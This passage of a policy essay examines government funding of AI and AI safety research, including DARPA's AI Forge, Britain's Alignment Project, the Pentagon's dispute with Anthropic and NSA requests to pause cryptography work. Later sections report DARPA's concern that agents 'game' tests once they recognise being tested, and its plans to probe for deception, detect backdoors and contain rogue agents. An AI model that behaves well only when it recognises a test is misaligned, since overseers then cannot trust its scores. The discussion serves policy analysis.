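| Venture capital investment | No effect | +12 |
| Any patent | Slightly negative, weak evidence | +8.9 |
| Unusually original patent | No effect | +7 |
| Another award from the same kind of program | Positive, weak evidence | No effect |

The open awards did better, although each was worth about $50,000, a third of the usual prescribed award. Winning a prescribed competition seemed mainly to help a company win more of them.

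Open competitions attracted younger companies, and more from places like Silicon Valley, but the gap remained when Howell and colleagues allowed for age, size and technology. Among 507 companies that had applied to a prescribed competition before trying an open one, winning an open award still raised the chance of an ordinary defence contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the prescribed competitions, winners produced more and better patents when the topic was less specific. Together, the three tests make it hard to attribute the whole effect to differences between the applicants, although the estimates are imprecise. One of the four economists worked for the Air Force, and another was an unpaid adviser to the Defense Department.

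### From firms to universities

Moretti and colleagues compare more defence research with less, and Howell and colleagues compare two ways of awarding it, so neither study compares military money with civilian money. The nearest thing to a civilian comparison is Howell's earlier study of the Department of Energy's version of the small-company program, which found strong benefits. That program's topics were less narrow than the Air Force's traditional ones, and about half of its winners in 2019 had not won in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the Defense Department. This suggests that how an agency writes its topics may matter more than whether it is military, though energy and defence companies differ in many other ways.

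The finding about private spending applies poorly to universities. Companies add their own money to defence contracts partly because they hope for bigger orders later. A psychology department has no product to sell the Navy and little money of its own to add. A grant brings it students and collaborators, which neither study counts.

Another difficulty is that the Air Force study followed companies for only a little over three years after the last awards. Over a period that short, ONR's support for Anderson would have looked like a failure, because the algebra results in Pittsburgh came twenty years after his early contracts. Patents and venture capital are also poor ways to judge a theory of memory.

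The likely explanation for the open competitions' success may carry over better. Companies knew of technologies that the Air Force had not heard of and so could not have asked for. Scientists are often in the same position towards an agency, perhaps more so, since nobody can specify a discovery in advance. ONR, for example, could not have asked for ACT-R in 1973. But Howell and colleagues also suggest that openness works best for modular technologies, which a buyer can swap in and out. An architecture is the opposite of modular, because its value lies in how its parts fit together. The blackboard architecture also came from a problem that DARPA had prescribed.

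Researchers could run a proper test on university science, because the National Institutes of Health, the main American sponsor of medical research, already funds both projects that scientists propose and projects on topics it has specified. Such a test is much less promising for general cognitive architectures. The field only ever had a few dozen serious applicants, and at DARPA a program manager chose among them, so there is no long ranked list of applicants with a funding cutoff.

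## What does this history suggest for government funding of AI and AI safety?

In the 1980s the Department of Defense paid for most of the federal government's basic AI research. By 2026 technology companies were spending far more on AI than any agency. US officials were also influencing the field through contract terms and private requests to stop certain research. The history of DARPA's and ONR's programs is therefore a better guide to academic research, which still depends on grants, than to what the companies do.

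### What governments pay for

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping its behavior in line with what people intend) and robustness against deliberate attack. In a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, the administration said that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use "in defense, national security, or other applications where lives are at stake."

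DARPA responded with AI Forge, which it runs with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests advanced models. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists fifteen research challenges. Officials developed them largely at a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA says it is funding the work because companies neglect military needs with no immediate commercial payoff. For example, the armed services want systems that act faster than people can supervise and still pass strict certification.

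DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information sent to universities in June, describes small, short projects, with awards of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher" that each last up to a year. DARPA expects to make several awards a year. It plans to give the universities access to the most advanced models and the computers to run them, and it wants the universities to share what they produce, preferably as open-source software. The office that issued the request is again called the Information Processing Techniques Office, its name under Licklider.

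Two other DARPA programs deal with assurance, or evidence that a system will work as intended. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, CLARA combines machine learning with automated reasoning because the military has been slow to adopt learned systems it cannot explain or verify. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* describes a team that will attack autonomous ground vehicles and helicopters, using methods including electronic warfare and hacking, to learn how much their AI's weaknesses would matter in battle.

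NSF helps researchers get computing power as well as money. In 2024 it launched a pilot of a shared national resource that gives them processors and data for AI experiments (House Science Committee, 2026).

The US government spends much more on using AI for science than on making AI safe. *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives* (Edwards, 2026) attributes $2.4 billion of that total to the Genesis Mission Consortium, part of an Energy Department effort to speed up research with AI. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the October awards included $159 million for twelve second-phase projects. These average about $13 million each, several times the size of a typical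 AI Forge award.

Britain's main grant fund for AI safety is the Alignment Project, led by the government's AI Security Institute. It launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Ministers said that without alignment research, powerful models might act in ways that are hard to anticipate or control, and that people will not adopt AI they do not trust. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the project also offers computing time, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Britain modelled partly on DARPA, co-funds the project.

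### How small the public share has become

In October 2026 Fortune reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending for the year totaling about $740 billion, or roughly $2 billion a day. At that rate, the four companies would spend the equivalent of the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million at $1.35 to the pound) in 26 minutes, ten AI Forge awards of $3 million each in 21 minutes, and the Genesis Mission's $2.4 billion in a little over a day.

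This comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets research grants against the companies' spending on buildings, chips and power supplies, not all of which is for AI. It would be better to compare the grants with the companies' spending on safety research, but the capital budgets do not show it. The figures do show that the companies can afford the largest computers. In the 1980s DARPA could help pay for the Connection Machine and give researchers access to a leading parallel computer. No AI Forge award would buy a university the equivalent today, so both AI Forge and the Alignment Project offer computing as well as money.

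A government that pays for only a small part of a field also loses the power to stop research by withdrawing its money. When Jack Schwartz let DARPA's contracts for expert-system tools run out, that work largely ended. If DARPA cancelled AI Forge, the companies would continue their own research on interpretability and control, and only the university projects would be at risk.

DARPA now has to persuade companies to use what it pays for. It says AI Forge will "de-risk" hard problems, meaning that universities will try uncertain ideas first and companies can then invest in those that work. This fits Roland and Shiman's view that DARPA does best when it fills gaps others leave. But companies also need to understand and control the models they sell, so some of the fifteen challenges may not be gaps. The companies at the workshop were well placed to say which challenges they would neglect, though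 they also stood to gain if the government paid for research they wanted.

### Influence through purchasing

*Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI would help the Defense Department apply AI to national security missions. The department was now buying from companies that had built their models mainly for other customers, and it soon quarrelled with one of them over terms.

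Anthropic would not allow the military to use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the two sides were negotiating a $200 million contract and that the Pentagon refused to let a private contractor set any limits.

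Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a court opinion, reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and it refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered its own offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

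The Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms and went to another supplier, as buyers usually can. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal within hours of the government's first moves against Anthropic. But Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, until a judge blocked the order. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. If so, Anthropic's other sales at risk were worth many times the disputed contract. DARPA never had this kind of power over Newell, because he had no other customers to lose.

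The courts have disagreed about whether Hegseth's actions were legal. In August District Judge Rita Lin struck down a designation under one law, ruling that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. In September an appeals court upheld a designation under another law by two votes to one. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company asked the court to reconsider. Morse (2026) wrote in November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear the case.

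The dispute was about the use of a finished model, not about research, but it could still affect what companies build. A supplier that promises to allow every lawful use may have to train a version that refuses less. The dispute also gave the government another reason to pay for interpretability. Its lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. With better tools, officials could check a model for hidden restrictions instead of trusting or banning its maker.

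### Influence through requests

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, reportedly got AI companies to pause research it had not funded. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, and told the government. The NSA then asked for a pause in such research, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed, according to two anonymous sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story. One source dated Anthropic's pause to October.

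VandeHei (2026) also reports the request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. Anthropic and OpenAI neither announced nor denied a pause in their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

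The same anonymous sources say the NSA is considering stricter rules. Researchers in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography, and the agency might see any significant result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian replied that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," so foreign companies would do the work instead.

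Secrecy could also cost some foreign cryptographers access to their own results if their work is classified. The Navy's secrecy about the sea floor did similar damage. The argument for secrecy is stronger here, though, because publishing too early could expose everyone who relies on the weakened encryption.

Private requests are harder to study than grants because they may leave no public document. For grants, Widder and colleagues could collect thousands of the Defense Department's calls for proposals. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he approves of how officials and companies handled the encryption problem.

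### Do scoring rules decide what gets built?

DARPA's speech contests, which rewarded accuracy but not integration, suggest that scores influence research. They may influence safety research even more, because a sponsor cannot easily tell whether a model is safe by watching it work. In AI Forge, DARPA wants new benchmarks for interpretability and robustness, and tests that predict how AI agents will behave in use.

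DARPA also warns that capable agents can "game" today's tests once they learn they are being tested, which a speech recogniser could not do. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of an agent and keeps the one that breaks the fewest rules in a test. That version may behave well everywhere, or only when it recognises a test, and the developer can't tell which from the score. A sponsor that pays for good scores could end up paying for agents that are better at recognising tests.

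An average score can miss rare disasters too. An agent that fails catastrophically once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of completing a 1,000-task test without such a failure. DARPA therefore wants evaluators to disrupt an agent's surroundings without warning, probe it for deception and estimate the risk of rare failures directly.

A scoring rule can only help funders choose among methods that somebody already knows how to build. The speech contests could reward statistical methods because researchers already had them, but numerical targets could not produce a generic expert system, which nobody knew how to build. Large companies judge their work by what customers will pay for, so a government score may hardly affect them unless a law or a big contract depends on it. Scores are most likely to influence universities and small firms that need the grant and have more than one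 workable method.

Program managers are not always free to choose how projects are judged. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) notes that Congress would fund Strategic Computing only if DARPA included concrete objectives and milestones. A manager who wanted to reward slower, more general work would first have had to persuade the people who approved the budget.

### Do short programs suit demonstrations better than theory?

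The evidence for this lesson is the contrast between ONR's twenty years of support for John Anderson and the crowded demonstration schedule of DARPA's land vehicle. Salisbury reports that observers of Strategic Computing also feared the plan depended on "scheduled breakthroughs", so that one missed date would delay all the work that relied on it.

AI Forge funds very short projects to address very large questions. Many current interpretability methods show only that some feature of the input mattered to a model's decision. DARPA wants to know which mechanism inside the model caused the decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress. In a year, a team might be able to change one mechanism in one model and check whether the model's decisions change as predicted. DARPA's stated aim, "a broadly applicable causal science of model behavior", would require the same result in many models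 and an explanation of why it holds. DARPA also plans to revise its list of challenges every six months, so a team can't be sure that its question will still be a priority when the project ends.

Funding for researchers in Britain is hardly more certain. In February 2026 the government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. The project's website now says that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though the AI Security Institute expects to offer other academic grants.

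Short deadlines do not rule out theory, however. HEARSAY-II's blackboard architecture came out of DARPA's five-year speech program. According to Govly's summary of a recent solicitation, DARPA is seeking "the theory and algorithms" for large groups of cooperating AI agents, to be delivered in phases of 9, 15 and 12 months with an evaluation of each phase. This shows that DARPA still asks for theory, but not that the work will produce it.

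Long programs also have a disadvantage when the technology changes quickly. Anderson studied human memory, which did not change between 1977 and 1997, but a twenty-year study of how 2026's language models work might be finished long after everyone had stopped using them. Some theoretical work has also become much faster. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in encryption while testing new models, rather than at the end of a long research program.

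The length of each contract may matter less than the chance of getting another. Soar's designers kept the same architecture through a series of contracts with different purposes. But DARPA knew them well, and a young researcher with one year of AI Forge funding has much less reason to start on a theory that will take five years.

### Whose safety does a sponsor mean?

DARPA defines AI control as techniques for systems that "reliably execute human intent", and the human is usually an operator on a mission. It wants researchers to find ways to contain agents "without degrading mission effectiveness" and to correct running agents without disrupting fast-paced operations. A system that does exactly what its operator orders would meet this standard even if the order harmed civilians.

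Military needs can settle a safety question in advance, as they did with continual learning. A system that keeps learning after deployment can adapt to an enemy's new tactics, but the enemy can also corrupt it with misleading data. DARPA "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make such systems secure. A sponsor mainly concerned with the public might have funded research into whether the military should use them at all. Military needs do not always favour the riskier choice, though, since the organisers of exercises had reasons to prefer simulated pilots that did not learn.

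The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic brought the two ideas of safety into conflict. Anthropic sees a model's refusal to take part in mass surveillance as a safeguard, while the Pentagon sees it as a fault that could appear during an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court's majority, took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

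Still, research on one kind of safety often helps with the other. A method that finds a hidden backdoor in a military model should find one in a hospital's model too. DARPA also wants ways to contain an automated scientist that "exhibits rogue behavior", and records that let investigators work out who was responsible for a failure. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so more reliable systems would also protect the public in that case.

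Civilian sponsors care about the adoption of AI as well as protection. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on". NSF says AI Forge could speed up the use of AI by industry and federal agencies. Officials who want people to use AI more have a reason to fund research that makes it trustworthy, but less reason to fund research that might show people should use it less.

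Research on reliability also cannot protect people from whoever controls the model. A government that wanted to watch its citizens would find a model that was easy to control and never refused useful. The Pentagon argues that the law, not the supplier, should set the limits. That is reasonable as long as the law is adequate and someone outside the department can check whether it is obeyed. Such checks are harder when intelligence agencies do the testing. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill to attack and test the most advanced models, though this may be an overstatement, since CAISI tests them too. CAISI is a civilian body, so the public is more likely to learn what it finds.

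### Do several funders protect neglected work?

A line of research is more likely to survive one sponsor's loss of interest if it has others. Anderson's tutors had several sponsors, while oceanographers had almost no source of funding besides the Navy.

AI safety now looks well protected, judging by its number of funders. The Alignment Project names sixteen backers, including government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia as well as charities, investors and companies. When the AI Action Plan appeared, Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, urged DARPA to include work that industry neglects, such as research on how many AI agents interact. One of AI Forge's challenges is to protect groups of agents when an enemy has taken over some of them, though DARPA may have reached this idea independently.

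But the fund's sixteen backers pool their money, so an applicant whom the project turns down cannot go to each of them separately for the same grant. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic also contribute. There is no sign that any of these companies influenced the choice of projects, and most members of the advisory board are academics. Still, a scientist who wanted to show that one of the companies' methods was unsafe might hesitate to apply.

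The companies are more directly involved in AI Forge. They helped choose its challenges, they are expected to supply models and computing, and their representatives may read the universities' submissions. A critic who lost favour with them could therefore lose access to a model as well as a grant, and a university cannot build a comparable model itself. Unlike early researchers on cognitive architectures, researchers who want to study the internals of the most advanced models need the owners' permission, however many sponsors are willing to fund them.

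Separate funders may also make the same choices, especially if they all follow academic fashion as the Defense Department often did. If every sponsor consults the same few experts, they will all neglect the same ideas. A neglected idea has a better chance if at least one sponsor uses different reviewers and is willing to fund work the others have rejected. But dividing a small budget among many sponsors can leave none of them able to afford a large experiment. Governments could ease this problem by having sponsors share computers and access to models while still choosing projects separately. NSF's pilot already provides such resources to researchers whose ideas may have no place in AI Forge.
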